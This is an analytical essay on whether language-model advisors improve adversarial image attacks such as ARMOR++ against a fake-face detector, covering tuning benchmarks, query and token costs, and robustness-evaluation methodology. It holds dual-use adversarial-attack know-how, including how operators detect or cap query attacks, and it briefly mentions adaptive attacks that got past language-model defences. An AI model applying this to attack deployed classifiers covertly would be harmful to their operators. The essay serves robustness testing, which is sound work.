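ARMOR++ revises its settings four times per picture rather than 300, and a language model's background knowledge should help most in a search that short. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, using eight standard classification tasks on tabular data. Each method chose among four types of classifier and tuned the chosen type's settings. The language model was Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration found so far, measured by cross-validation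 on the training data and averaged over the tasks and five random seeds.

| Method | 1 trial | 3 trials | 5 trials | 12 trials | 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.1% | – |
| Random search | 83.7% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| TPE | 86.7% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |

The language model's apparent five-point lead over random search at the start comes from its first trial, a default configuration that the researchers chose by hand and the program scores before calling the model. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same first trial, it was only 0.20 points behind after two trials, had caught up by the fifth, and was 0.37 points ahead by the twelfth. On held-out test data, the language model's final choices were no more accurate than the default.

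A better model than Haiku might have kept its lead. Rodrigues and colleagues also ran seven language models through the same procedure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 89.9% after six proposals, while random search with the shared default reached only about 89.5% after 12 trials. Almost all of Sonnet's advantage over Haiku seems to come from a single task, *vehicle*. On that task the default was 73.5% accurate on test data, and Haiku never moved away from it, while random search found a configuration with 82.4%. Sonnet and Qwen3.7-max reached 82.0%, but GPT-5-chat reached only 75.1%. Without *vehicle*, all seven models tie on test accuracy. *Vehicle* also accounts for the whole difference in test accuracy between Haiku and TPE.

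*VEHBench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, shows a similar pattern. Language models design devices that draw electricity from vibration, with six simulator queries per task. On one of its two measures, CMA-ES scored 0.099 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.390. A fixed rule that made no queries scored 0.306, so a sensible starting point may account for most of Gemini's lead. The six-query limit also put CMA-ES at a severe disadvantage, because it used batches of eight candidates and never completed one.

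*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to ARMOR's situation. The benchmark uses the code of 30 machine-learning research projects and gives each method five tries at improving the results. The language models could read the logs and several measurements from each earlier run, while the optimisers received only the main score. On the benchmark's scale, 0 matches the starting settings, 1 matches the published result, and a negative score means the method made the results worse.

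| Method | Score on the last try |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 |
| Random search | −0.034 |
| TPE | −0.113 |

The scoring puts random search at a disadvantage because it counts only the last of the five tries. The last random draw is no better on average than the first, and anyone using random search would keep the best. Counting the best try would raise random search's score, and probably the language models' scores too, so the true gap is uncertain. Sonnet's lead of 0.44 over random search is more likely to remain under that scoring than Qwen3-32B's lead of 0.18, though Huai and colleagues ran Sonnet only once.

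That last result matters because ARMOR's advisor is apparently the same model. Huai and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-32B uses feedback. When they showed it the starting result but withheld the outcomes of its own tries, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052. A model of this kind can therefore learn something from four or five results, but it is unclear whether it learns enough to beat the best of five random tries.

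### Agents that write their own analysis

The most favourable evidence for language models comes from *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of using the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one, the model reads the task description and the history and replies with new settings. In the other, it works as an agent that can also run code between trials, for example to fit a formula to the results so far. The table covers three of the paper's five domains and gives the number of trials each method had after a shared set of starting points. Higher scores are better.

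| Method | Training classifiers and similar models (25 trials) | Mathematical test functions (100) | Database settings (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that can run code | 0.554 | 0.661 | 0.525 |
| Language model without code | 0.519 | 0.460 | 0.388 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.432 | 0.497 | 0.531 |
| TuRBO | 0.387 | 0.592 | 0.660 |
| CMA-ES | 0.361 | 0.484 | 0.499 |
| TPE | 0.344 | 0.481 | 0.458 |
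| Random search | 0.273 | 0.216 | 0.219 |

TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation that concentrates on one promising part of the range at a time. The agent outperformed it in four of the five domains, including chip layout and molecular design, while TuRBO did better on databases.

ARMOR's advisor works like the version in the second row, since it reads a history and replies without running any analysis. That version beat every optimiser at tuning model training, the task with the fewest trials and the most familiar settings. On test functions and databases, it lost to all four optimisers and beat only random search. Much of the agent's strength must therefore come from the code it writes, which an advisor like ARMOR's doesn't do.

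The scoring also favours a fast start. Chen and colleagues give 70% of the weight to the average quality over the whole run and 30% to the final result:

$$S = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} q(y_j^\star) + 0.3 \cdot q(y_B^\star).$$

Here $B$ is the number of trials and $q(y_j^\star)$ is the quality of the best result after trial $j$. A method that jumps to 0.6 at once and stays there scores 0.6, while one that climbs steadily from 0 to 0.8 scores about 0.52, although its final settings are better. Early progress matters most when an attack stops after five rounds. If the attack has no limit on its length, Ferreira and colleagues' measure, the best result at the end, is more suitable.

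Chen and colleagues also looked at what the agent relied on. On six practical tasks, hiding the names and meanings of the settings lowered its average score from 0.595 to 0.465. Adding expert advice to the names didn't help, and the average fell slightly from 0.595 to 0.569. In another experiment, the agent's advantage came early in the search. Starting with the agent and then switching to TuRBO scored 0.570, about the same as using the agent throughout (0.569), while using TuRBO throughout scored 0.475.

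### Choosing methods and choosing numbers

Two larger studies support language models more indirectly. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam videos. After 50 experiments, the language models' best detector had an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

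The comparison favours the language models. Li starts the count after the last of several software repairs. By then the language models had run more than 7,000 experiments and settled on the best component for reading video, while random search started with no earlier results. Li also ran TPE, but only on configurations that the language models had already proposed. TPE reached 0.987, as did choosing from those configurations at random, so the study doesn't compare language models with TPE on equal terms.

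Li's more useful finding is that the choice of network components explained 94% of the variation in results, and the numerical settings only 6%. The first figure drops to 50% when every combination of components has the same number of experiments, but that is still a large share. If the same is true of attacks, a language model may be more useful for picking the method than for adjusting its settings. The largest differences in the transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues were also between methods.

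For part of the same project's 27 days, the software ignored the loss settings that the agents specified. The agents kept proposing configurations, and people had to debug the software to find the fault. Software faults of this kind affected nearly 9,000 experiments. An attack on a defence that blocks gradients has a similar problem, because changing the step size has no effect and a controller that only proposes settings may never identify the cause.

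Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared language models with human experts on eight machine-learning research tasks. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, which means, roughly, that it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95% interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because the tasks differ so much.

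Jaffe and Sherburn didn't include an optimiser, and much of the work they measured isn't tuning. When they sorted the submitted solutions by type, most solutions from runs less than half as efficient as the expert followed a known recipe with adjusted settings, while most from the more efficient runs combined several known techniques. An optimiser with a fixed list of settings can't combine techniques, so beating human experts on these tasks doesn't imply that a language model would beat TPE at choosing numbers.

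The study suggests that results from early 2026 may already be out of date for the best models. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025 by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, and the strongest model Ferreira and colleagues tested, Opus 4.6, is several versions behind Opus 5.5.

### How much of this applies to attacks

Language models have an advantage when tuning an attack on a single picture because there are so few rounds. ARMOR++ runs for five, and Optuna's TPE would choose settings at random in all of them. A more realistic rival to a language model is a good default followed by random changes. Sonnet 4.6 seems to beat that in five tries, but Haiku does not. A language model can also interpret ARMOR++'s separate measurements for each attack, whereas a standard optimiser would receive only one combined score, which wouldn't show that the warp was spoiling the picture.

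But running only five rounds is a design choice. ARMOR++ never queries its target, so only computing time limits the number of trials, and attacking one picture is usually much quicker than training a network. With a few hundred trials per picture, the search would be more like the one in which TPE and CMA-ES beat Qwen. Classical optimisers would also avoid the price of the language model's calls.

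An optimiser can also learn from one picture to the next. Five rounds on each of the 713 test pictures make 3,565 trials, about ten times as many as TPE had in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment. That should be plenty to find good common values for ARMOR++'s 18 settings, since 32 trials were enough to tune each version of the minimum-norm attack. A controller that adjusts settings for each picture would then have to improve on a strong default, which Haiku failed to do. It would have even less to gain on a simple attack such as PGD, because Auto-PGD already sets the step size and only a few other choices remain.

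The case for a classical optimiser is less clear when the attack must transfer from surrogates to a different target classifier. With results only from the surrogates, the optimiser would fit the settings more and more closely to them, so more trials could make the attack transfer worse. A language model might avoid this if it has learned which kinds of change tend to transfer, but it too would have no results from the target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

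On this evidence, a language model is probably best used at the start of an attack, to choose the methods and the first settings. An optimiser would then adjust those settings. In ARMOR++, that would mean keeping the conductor and replacing the advisor with an optimiser, so the loop would no longer need a language model.

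## What the loop costs

An optimiser proposes new settings in a fraction of a second with almost no compute. ARMOR's advisor has to read the history and write a reply for each of three attacks in every round. This extra work is probably small relative to the rest of the round, which uses a lot of compute.

The account has four entries: gradient computations on the surrogates, queries to the target, language-model calls and waiting time. For each one, the total for a picture is

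$$C = C_0 + R\,(A + M + L),$$

where $C_0$ is the start-up cost and $R$ the number of rounds. $A$, $M$ and $L$ are what the attack runs, the mixing evaluations and the language-model calls add per round. Some of these terms are zero. The language model's calls, for instance, add nothing to the count of target queries.

### ARMOR's account

Lee and colleagues report 1,000 steps per Carlini–Wagner run, 500 mixing steps per round and a limit of 10,000 queries per picture. Their algorithm calls the vision-language model and the conductor once each at the start, then calls the advisor once per attack, or three times a round. They don't report the running time, token count, monetary cost or number of rounds ARMOR ran.

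The remaining figures are inferences. Each Carlini–Wagner step should need one gradient from each of the two surrogates. Each mixing step should need one query, because the mixing score includes the target's confidence. The limit then allows at most 20 rounds and 60 advisor calls, or 19 rounds if the initial query on the unaltered image also counts. ARMOR++ stops after five rounds, so the table shows that case too.

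| Entry, per picture | 1 round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate gradients (Carlini–Wagner only) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Target queries | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Language-model calls, with start-up | 5 | 17 | 62 |
| Waiting for the language model | 1.5 min | 3.6 min | 11 min |

The last row assumes that each reply is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and that the advisor's three replies arrive at the same time. AnotherWrapper's *Qwen3 32B Pricing* gives a speed of 32 tokens a second, so a reply of that length takes 31 seconds.

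The gradient row gives a minimum, because Lee and colleagues don't publish the number of steps for JSMA or the warp. JSMA may also be slow because it compares pairs of values, which the gradient count doesn't include. A picture with 150,528 values has about 11.3 billion pairs, too many for any practical program to compare at every step, so ARMOR must use some shortcut.

ARMOR runs for at most twenty rounds. Lee and colleagues write that the attacker has no access to the target, so their query limit may count passes through the surrogates instead. If it counted every surrogate pass, each round would use 2,000 passes for the Carlini–Wagner gradients and 1,000 for mixing, and ARMOR would have to stop after three rounds.

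On either reading, the mixer accounts for a large share of the resources ARMOR uses and practically all of its target queries. Five hundred steps is a lot for choosing three weights that add up to one, since trying every combination in increments of 0.1 would take only 66 evaluations. The mixer is probably a better place than the language model to start reducing the resources ARMOR needs against a real target.

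### AutoAttack's fixed work

Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack at 19 gradient-based runs of 100 steps each, or 1,900 steps, plus 5,000 queries for Square Attack. An Auto-PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass. Mao and colleagues' count of 4,850 gradient computations probably refers to another version of the suite or another way of counting. One round of ARMOR's Carlini–Wagner attack computes 2,000 gradients, about as many as all of AutoAttack's gradient-based runs combined.

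Each attack in AutoAttack skips the pictures that an earlier attack has made the network misclassify, so only a picture that survives every attack needs the full number of gradient steps and queries. One robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests was 87% accurate before the attacks, 52% after the first and 49% after the last. For that network, AutoAttack would need at most about 1,000 gradient steps and 2,500 queries per picture on average.

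Those queries go to a model that the tester already has, so each is just one more pass through the network. In ARMOR's transfer test, AutoAttack-PGD built its attacks entirely on the surrogates and queried the target only once per picture, to check the result. It fooled the target on 139 pictures with 710 queries. ARMOR fooled it on 281 and may have used up to 7.1 million queries, if it ran as its formulas describe.

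### The language model's bill

The estimate below is based on guesses of 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens for each call, including the image-analysis call. The input contains the instructions and the history, which grows each round.

Anyone can download the model ARMOR uses as its advisor, and Lee and colleagues ran their models on their own workstation and rented servers. For those who pay by the token instead, DeepInfra's *Qwen3-32B* page lists prices of $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40. OpenAI's cheaper current model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $2 and $10, according to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

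| Test | Qwen3-32B | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 710 pictures, 5 rounds | $6 | $190 | $770 |
| 710 pictures, 20 rounds | $23 | $700 | $2,800 |
| 10,000 pictures, 5 rounds | $88 | $2,700 | $10,900 |
| 10,000 pictures, 20 rounds | $320 | $9,900 | $39,700 |

The loop is cheap to run with the model ARMOR uses, but cost becomes an objection with a frontier model, at least for test sets as large as those AutoAttack's users routinely attack. This is a problem because, in the earlier evidence on tuning, the models that clearly beat random search in a few tries were mostly the expensive ones.

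The table's estimates could be wrong by a large factor, mainly because of the length of the replies. A model that reasons at length before answering produces many more tokens than the answer contains. Willison asked GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs the same per token as Claude Fable 5.2, to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The drawing cost about 12 cents at one reasoning setting and 89 cents at the highest. The table assumes about 6 cents per call; at 89 cents, its last entry would be $550,000. Tuning an attack is a different task, but the spread shows how much the reasoning setting can affect the cost. The choice of host matters less. DigitalOcean charges $0.25 and $0.55 for Qwen3-32B, which would multiply the costs in that column by about two and a half.

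ARMOR's loop ends when the attack has "converged", a condition that Lee and colleagues don't define. If the loop stops as soon as the target is fooled, stopping early would cut the total number of calls by only about a third, even if all 281 successes came in the first round, because the 429 failures would still run to the limit. Lee and colleagues also average their results over three random seeds, which triples the number of calls for anyone who does the same.

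Anthropic charged half price for its 5.1 models when customers submitted requests in batches and accepted slower replies. A closed loop can use this discount only by running all the images together, with one batch per round, so 20 rounds mean waiting for 20 batches. Anthropic also charged $0.20 per million tokens for input stored from an earlier call, which helps because each call repeats most of the history. Even if all the input were stored, the total would fall only from $39,700 to about $25,200, because most of the cost is for output.

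A user might not get the frontier model, because Anthropic routes many queries flagged by its cybersecurity safeguards to a less capable model. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would reroute requests to tune an attack on a fake-face detector.

### Waiting for the reply

For ARMOR, time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If we assume that one gradient takes a hundredth of a second, a round's 2,000 Carlini–Wagner gradients take 20 seconds. The advisor's reply adds 31 seconds. Leaving aside the mixer and the other two attacks, a numerical rule could run five rounds in the time the language model takes to run two. Any test of whether the advisor is worth using should therefore give the rule those extra rounds.

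A language model's advice adds relatively little time when each trial is slow. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, each trial took five minutes, so half a minute of advice would add about a tenth to that time. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from model training to image attacks, where a program can often try a setting faster than a language model can generate advice about it.

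The wait is also why language models adjust settings between runs rather than within them. Querying the model at each of the 1,000 Carlini–Wagner steps would take more than eight hours per run. Auto-PGD's rule, which adjusts the step size during a run, adds no such wait.

Attacking many pictures at once reduces the total time spent waiting for the language model. At 20 rounds each, attacking 710 pictures one after another would involve five and a half days of waiting. Attacking 50 at a time would reduce that to under three hours, if the host can serve that many requests without slowing down. The wait for each picture would still be 11 minutes.

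### Cheaper models, the same number of queries

The loop will cost less money over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The rate is 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. If the 13-fold rate held for attack tuning, the $39,700 test would cost about $3,000 in a year.

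That condition is far from certain. Roodman and Bye measured mathematics, science questions and games such as chess, and they warn against reading their numbers as exact. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a slower fall in price, 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance. It also found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. People tend to spend the savings on stronger models and longer reasoning. The price of the best model falls more slowly than the price of last year's performance. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than the version before it.

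None of this changes the query count in the second row of the account. At 500 queries per round, 20 rounds take 10,000 queries whether the advisor's replies cost six cents or nothing. A cheaper language model doesn't make the target's answers more informative. A more skilled one might need fewer rounds, whatever its price. Cheap advice could even increase the number of queries, since it removes one of the reasons to stop.

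Unless the tester owns the target, its operator can also make the attack more expensive or harder to run. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, 10,000 queries would cost $10, more than the Claude Fable 5.2 calls used on the same picture and about 300 times as much as the Qwen calls. Operators can cap the number of queries from one customer. They may also notice the attack, because hundreds of nearly identical copies of one face don't look like ordinary use. An operator can also return only the label, without the confidence, which would disable ARMOR's mixing score and its stagnation rule as written.

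### Spreading the cost

A tester can pay for the language model once and use the results on many pictures. If the search costs $S$ in total, the attack itself costs $r$ per picture and there are $N$ pictures, the cost of each is

$$\frac{S}{N} + r.$$

Running the full loop with Claude Fable 5.2 on a sample of 100 pictures would cost about $400. The tester could then attack the other 9,900 with the settings that worked best, without further language-model calls. Mao and colleagues' search for an attack chain took three GPU-days, which is 26 GPU-seconds per picture for 10,000 pictures but six GPU-minutes per picture for 710. Tuning once per model is therefore worthwhile for a large test set or a model that the tester will attack repeatedly, but the settings are then not adapted to each picture.

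One compromise is to keep only the two start-up calls. The settings would still depend on the picture, but the number of calls per picture would fall from 62 to two, and 10,000 pictures would cost about $1,300 with Claude Fable 5.2. Judging by the tests of ARMOR++, these two calls may also be the most valuable.

Another option is to call the advisor only when the attack stagnates, which the strategist already checks for. If a fifth of the rounds stagnated, a 20-round attack would need 12 advisor calls instead of 60. The reduction would be smallest on images that resist the attack, which were the majority in ARMOR's test. The advisor would also see the least helpful histories, in which several settings have given nearly the same poor result. Still, occasional advice seemed to be enough for CMA-ES in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments.

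The most thorough method is to distil the advisor's choices into a rule. The tester records the advisor's inputs and the changes it made, then fits a small program to them. Five rounds on 710 pictures would give 8,520 examples, excluding the first round, when the history is still empty. That should be enough if the rule takes only the three measurements and the current settings as input. Yatsura and colleagues' controllers for Square Attack were also very small, although they learned from the attack's results rather than from a language model's advice.

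A distilled rule would copy the advisor's mistakes, and it might work only on detectors like those in the records. But it would run in microseconds, and comparing it with the advisor on new pictures would be a useful experiment. If the rule did as well, the language model would have been needed only to find it. If the rule did clearly worse, the advisor must be using something in the history or the picture that three numbers don't capture. Nobody seems to have tried this with an image attack.

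## What a closed-loop agent is worth as a test of robustness

An attack that is too slow or expensive for most real attackers can still be useful for measuring a classifier's robustness. A tester usually owns the classifier and can wait for the result. The tester cares about how much they can learn about the classifier from the attack, and a high success rate is only part of that.

### What a single success proves

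When an agent reports that an altered picture fools the classifier, anyone can check the claim without trusting the agent, by subtracting the original picture from the altered one and querying the classifier once. If every pixel change is within the budget and the classifier gets the picture wrong, the classifier isn't robust on that picture, regardless of how the change was found.

Every attack therefore gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, and adding another attack can only lower that limit or leave it where it was. Let $s_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the classifier still gets picture $x_i$ right after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ pictures, the true robust accuracy $R$ satisfies

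$$R \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a s_a(x_i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_a(x_i).$$

The middle expression is the per-image worst case, in which an image counts as robust only if the classifier still gets it right under every attack. The expression on the right is the result of the best single attack. In this example, the classifier gets all ten images right before the attacks.

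| Attack | Pictures fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
| A and B, worst case per image | 1 to 7 | 30% |

Attack B looks weaker than A but lowers the limit by 20 points. Weaker attacks also lower the limit in practice. On one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, the four attacks in AutoAttack individually left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, and together they left 29.35%.

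Agents can contribute in the same way. For each rival attack, Korgialas and colleagues published the number of images on which ARMOR++ fooled the classifier and the rival failed, and the number on which the reverse happened. Their counts for ViT-B/16 are enough to work out some combined results.

| Attacks | Pictures fooled (of 713) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack-PGD | 140 | 80.4% |
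| ARMOR | 282 | 60.4% |
| ARMOR++ | 316 | 55.7% |
| ARMOR++ and AutoAttack-PGD | 339 | 52.5% |
| ARMOR++ and ARMOR | 356 | 50.1% |

The limits that include ARMOR++ hold for a budget of 16/255, the most it may use, and not for the nominal 8/255.

Korgialas and colleagues call the 55.7% the detector's "adversarial reliability" and give it a 95% lower bound of 52.5%. The bound accounts for random variation in which pictures were sampled, but not for the possibility of a better attack. Adding ARMOR, an older attack from the same group, lowers the figure on the same pictures to 50.1%, which is below that bound.

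Even 50.1% probably far overstates how well the detector would hold up against an attacker with access to the network. AutoAttack-PGD fooled all three surrogates on every picture when it could use their gradients, and an undefended ViT-B/16 would probably not do much better. The results in the table are useful estimates of how exposed the detector is to attackers without that access, but the owner would learn more about its worst case by running plain PGD on it directly.

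Only a proof can give a lower limit on a classifier's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack showed that the accuracy was at most 93.96%. So no attack, with or without a language model, could lower the 93.96% figure by more than 0.64 points.

### Ranking classifiers

An upper limit can show that a classifier is weak, but it isn't enough to rank two classifiers. Write the measured robust accuracy as $\hat R = R + g$, where $g$ is the share of pictures that the attack failed to break although some permitted change would have fooled the classifier. For classifiers A and B,

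$$\hat R_A - \hat R_B = (R_A - R_B) + (g_A - g_B).$$

Suppose the true robust accuracy is 50% for classifier A and 45% for classifier B. An agent works on A for 20 rounds and fails to find attacks that exist for 2% of the pictures. On B it stops after five rounds because progress has stalled, and it misses attacks for 10% of the pictures. The measured values are then 52% for A and 55% for B, so B wrongly appears more robust. The error arises because the agent gave up sooner on B than on A. Stopping after a successful attack doesn't distort the measurement, since one success is enough to show that the classifier isn't robust on that picture.

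A fixed suite avoids this by setting the same limit on effort for every classifier. The gaps can still differ, because some defences hide their gradients better than others.

Raising the budget distorts the test in a different way. ARMOR's stagnation rule depends on the target's confidence, so it should trigger more often on a classifier that resists the attack. The more robust classifier then faces larger changes to the image, which hides part of its advantage. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack stay within the limits that a defence is claimed to withstand. A success outside those limits may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

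At the end of a run, ARMOR++ picks the final picture by surrogate confidence, so a candidate at 14/255 can displace one at 8/255 that would also have fooled the target. If it kept the best candidate for each budget, a single run would give separate limits at 8/255, 10/255, and so on.

Ranking attacks also requires giving each one equal computing power. Korgialas and colleagues count about 13,400 passes through the surrogates per image for ARMOR++, excluding those used for mixing, compared with 5,000 for AutoAttack-PGD and 300 for MI-FGSM. They don't claim to have equalized computing power across the attacks.

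### Random answers and hidden targets

Some defended classifiers make random choices while processing a picture, so a single wrong answer is much weaker evidence that an attack works. Suppose such a classifier errs 20% of the time on any slightly altered version of a picture. An agent that tries up to ten versions and stops at the first error will report success 89% of the time, because $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$, but the picture it returns will still fool the classifier only 20% of the time.

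The way to check an attack on a classifier that makes random choices is to submit the final picture several more times and count only the new answers. Croce and Hein average their results for such classifiers over five runs. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choices to check that the attack works, then gradually restoring the randomness. Korgialas and colleagues tested ARMOR++ on a detector that randomly resizes its input, and the attack's success rate fell from 44.3% to 27.6%. They didn't adapt the attack to the resizing, and they acknowledge that a full test would have to.

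An experiment tests transfer only if the attack does not use the target's outputs. If the agent sees the target's confidence, as ARMOR's formulas allow, the experiment tests a query attack instead. ARMOR++ prevents this within a run, but information can also leak between runs. If researchers revise a prompt or a threshold after seeing results on ViT-B/16, that network is no longer an unseen target. To avoid this, they could hold out another network until every setting is final.

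The combined results above have a similar limitation. Some of the 356 pictures that fooled the classifier needed two submissions, so 356 out of 713 isn't the success rate of an attacker who gets one try per picture.

### What the standard guidance asks for

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits, show that the attack has converged, report all settings and how they chose them, and release the code and trained model. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

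To check convergence, they recommend doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. For an agent, the equivalent is doubling the number of rounds. ARMOR++ stops after five, so the obvious check is a run of ten. The tester would have to fix the perturbation budget first, because extra rounds give the strategist more chances to raise it. A higher success rate could then come from larger changes to the image.

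A language-model loop also makes failures harder to diagnose. Tramèr and colleagues preferred simple attacks partly because a tester can more easily tell why one failed. When ARMOR++ fails on a picture, the cause could be the map of regions, the starting settings, any of five attacks, the blend or the advisor.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns part of such guidance into six automatic checks. Each check tests for one way a gradient attack can go wrong and is paired with a fix. The last column is an assessment of whether ARMOR++'s advisor, which can change only the attacks' settings, could apply that fix.

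| Warning sign | Fix | Could the advisor apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use a smooth stand-in for the faulty component | No |
| The loss varies by 10% or more between nearly identical pictures | Average over random draws | Partly |
| The attack found a success but returned a later failure | Keep the best picture | No, but a few lines of code can |
| The loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Change the step size or add steps | Yes |
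| The picture fools the surrogate but not the target | Attack the complete target | No |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss | Only by adjusting weights |

The fifth sign appears on 397 of the 713 pictures in the ARMOR++ test, which are all the pictures where the attack failed to change the detector's classification. Those failures are the result in a study of transfer, but in a test of the detector they are a warning that the attack has been working on the wrong model.

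Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, using 100 pictures for each. Their results illustrate when tuning is enough. An ensemble of networks had seemed 48% robust because its designers ran PGD for only ten steps. Its robust accuracy fell to zero with 100 steps, and also with Auto-PGD, which didn't need anyone to adjust the step size. Another defence compressed each picture and distorted the network's scores. Auto-PGD, transferred from the undefended network, left it 51% robust, but an attack that used stand-ins for the compression and the distortion left it only 1% robust.

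The checks can also flag an evaluation whose error is small. On six more recent defences, Auto-PGD with no limit on the change failed on at least two of the ten pictures tried, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six robustness figures are unreliable. But stronger attacks lowered the results of the leading models on the early RobustBench leaderboard by only hundredths of a point. A warning is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Pintor and colleagues also point out that the absence of warnings doesn't prove that a classifier is robust.

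A program can compute all six signs, but someone must then decide what to change, and Pintor and colleagues consider the last two fixes hard to automate. A language-model agent could read the warnings and try those two fixes, but it would need to edit the attack's code, not just its settings.

### Repeating an agent's attack

If the tester publishes the altered pictures, other researchers can easily check an agent's successes. They need only those pictures, the originals and the classifier, so the check still works if the language model is no longer available.

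Replaying the attack takes only a little more information. In ARMOR++, the language models supply a map of regions, starting values and changes to the settings, and ordinary code does everything else. Five rounds on 713 pictures with 18 settings produce 64,170 numbers, which fit in a small file. With those numbers, the maps, the starting limits and the random seeds, anyone could rerun the attack without calling a language model. The log should also record each round's budget, so that readers can separate successes at 8/255 from those that needed a larger budget.

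Repeating the agent's decisions on a new classifier is harder, because it requires the same language model, prompts and decoding settings. ARMOR++ uses models that anyone can download and store. Korgialas and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero for the conductor and the advisor. The model that analyses the picture runs at 0.2, because at zero it produced malformed output. They ran everything with three seeds, and the standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.2 points.

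A hosted model is riskier because its operator can update or withdraw it. Anthropic also sends some flagged requests to a less capable model, which would add to the problem because different models could then control the attacks on different images in the same test. A tester should at least record which model answered each call.

Korgialas and colleagues take a majority vote over three seeds, so a picture that fools the detector in only one run counts as a failed attack. This is reasonable for describing how the attack usually performs. But for measuring the detector's robustness, one verified success is enough to prove a mistake, and the vote discards mistakes that occur in only one run. Counting every success would lower the upper limit on the detector's robustness by an amount that depends on how often the seeds disagree.

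### A measure borrowed from software testing

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, propose a general way to evaluate programs that choose each input in response to earlier results. They apply it mainly to fuzzers, which look for software bugs by repeatedly altering a program's input. Their basic measure is the share of rounds that trigger a bug, averaged over repeated runs. If $B$ rounds trigger a bug in the course of $M$ runs of $T$ rounds each, it is

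$$\hat P = \frac{B}{MT}.$$

The share of rounds that succeed doesn't suit robustness tests, where one success per picture is enough. Suppose one attack succeeds in one round out of five on each of ten pictures. Another succeeds in all five rounds on four pictures and never on the rest. The second attack scores 40% and the first 20%, even though the first fooled the classifier on all ten pictures.

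Xu and colleagues compare the bugs each fuzzer finds with the total found by all the fuzzers together, because nobody knows the true number of bugs. A tester could score attacks on an image classifier the same way. Of the 356 pictures on which ARMOR or ARMOR++ fooled the classifier, ARMOR++ succeeded on 89% and ARMOR on 79%. Adding an attack that succeeded on other pictures would lower both scores, so they can be used to compare attacks within one study but not across studies.

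Xu and colleagues also test whether a run was long enough, instead of assuming a standard length. In their experiments with nine fuzzers, many needed 24 hours on one program, and on another program 47 hours wasn't enough. Five rounds may also be enough for one classifier and too few for another. Their theory assumes a fixed rule for choosing inputs, and they suggest splitting a run into periods if the rule changes. For an agent, switching to a new version of the language model would begin a new period.

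### Choosing a test for the purpose

A fixed suite is better for comparing many classifiers because it takes little compute, anyone can repeat it, and its settings don't depend on how long the tester is willing to tune them. A closed-loop agent could be used this way only with a frozen model, a fixed number of rounds and a fixed budget, and it would then amount to a suite that takes more compute to run.

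To claim that a defence is secure, one has to test it with an attack designed against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about defences for language models. Strong adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve defences it covers over 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly found success rates near zero. An agent that only tunes settings can't meet this requirement when an attack fails because of its loss or gradient. Coding agents come closer, since some in AutoAdvExBench broke real defences by writing attacks for them.

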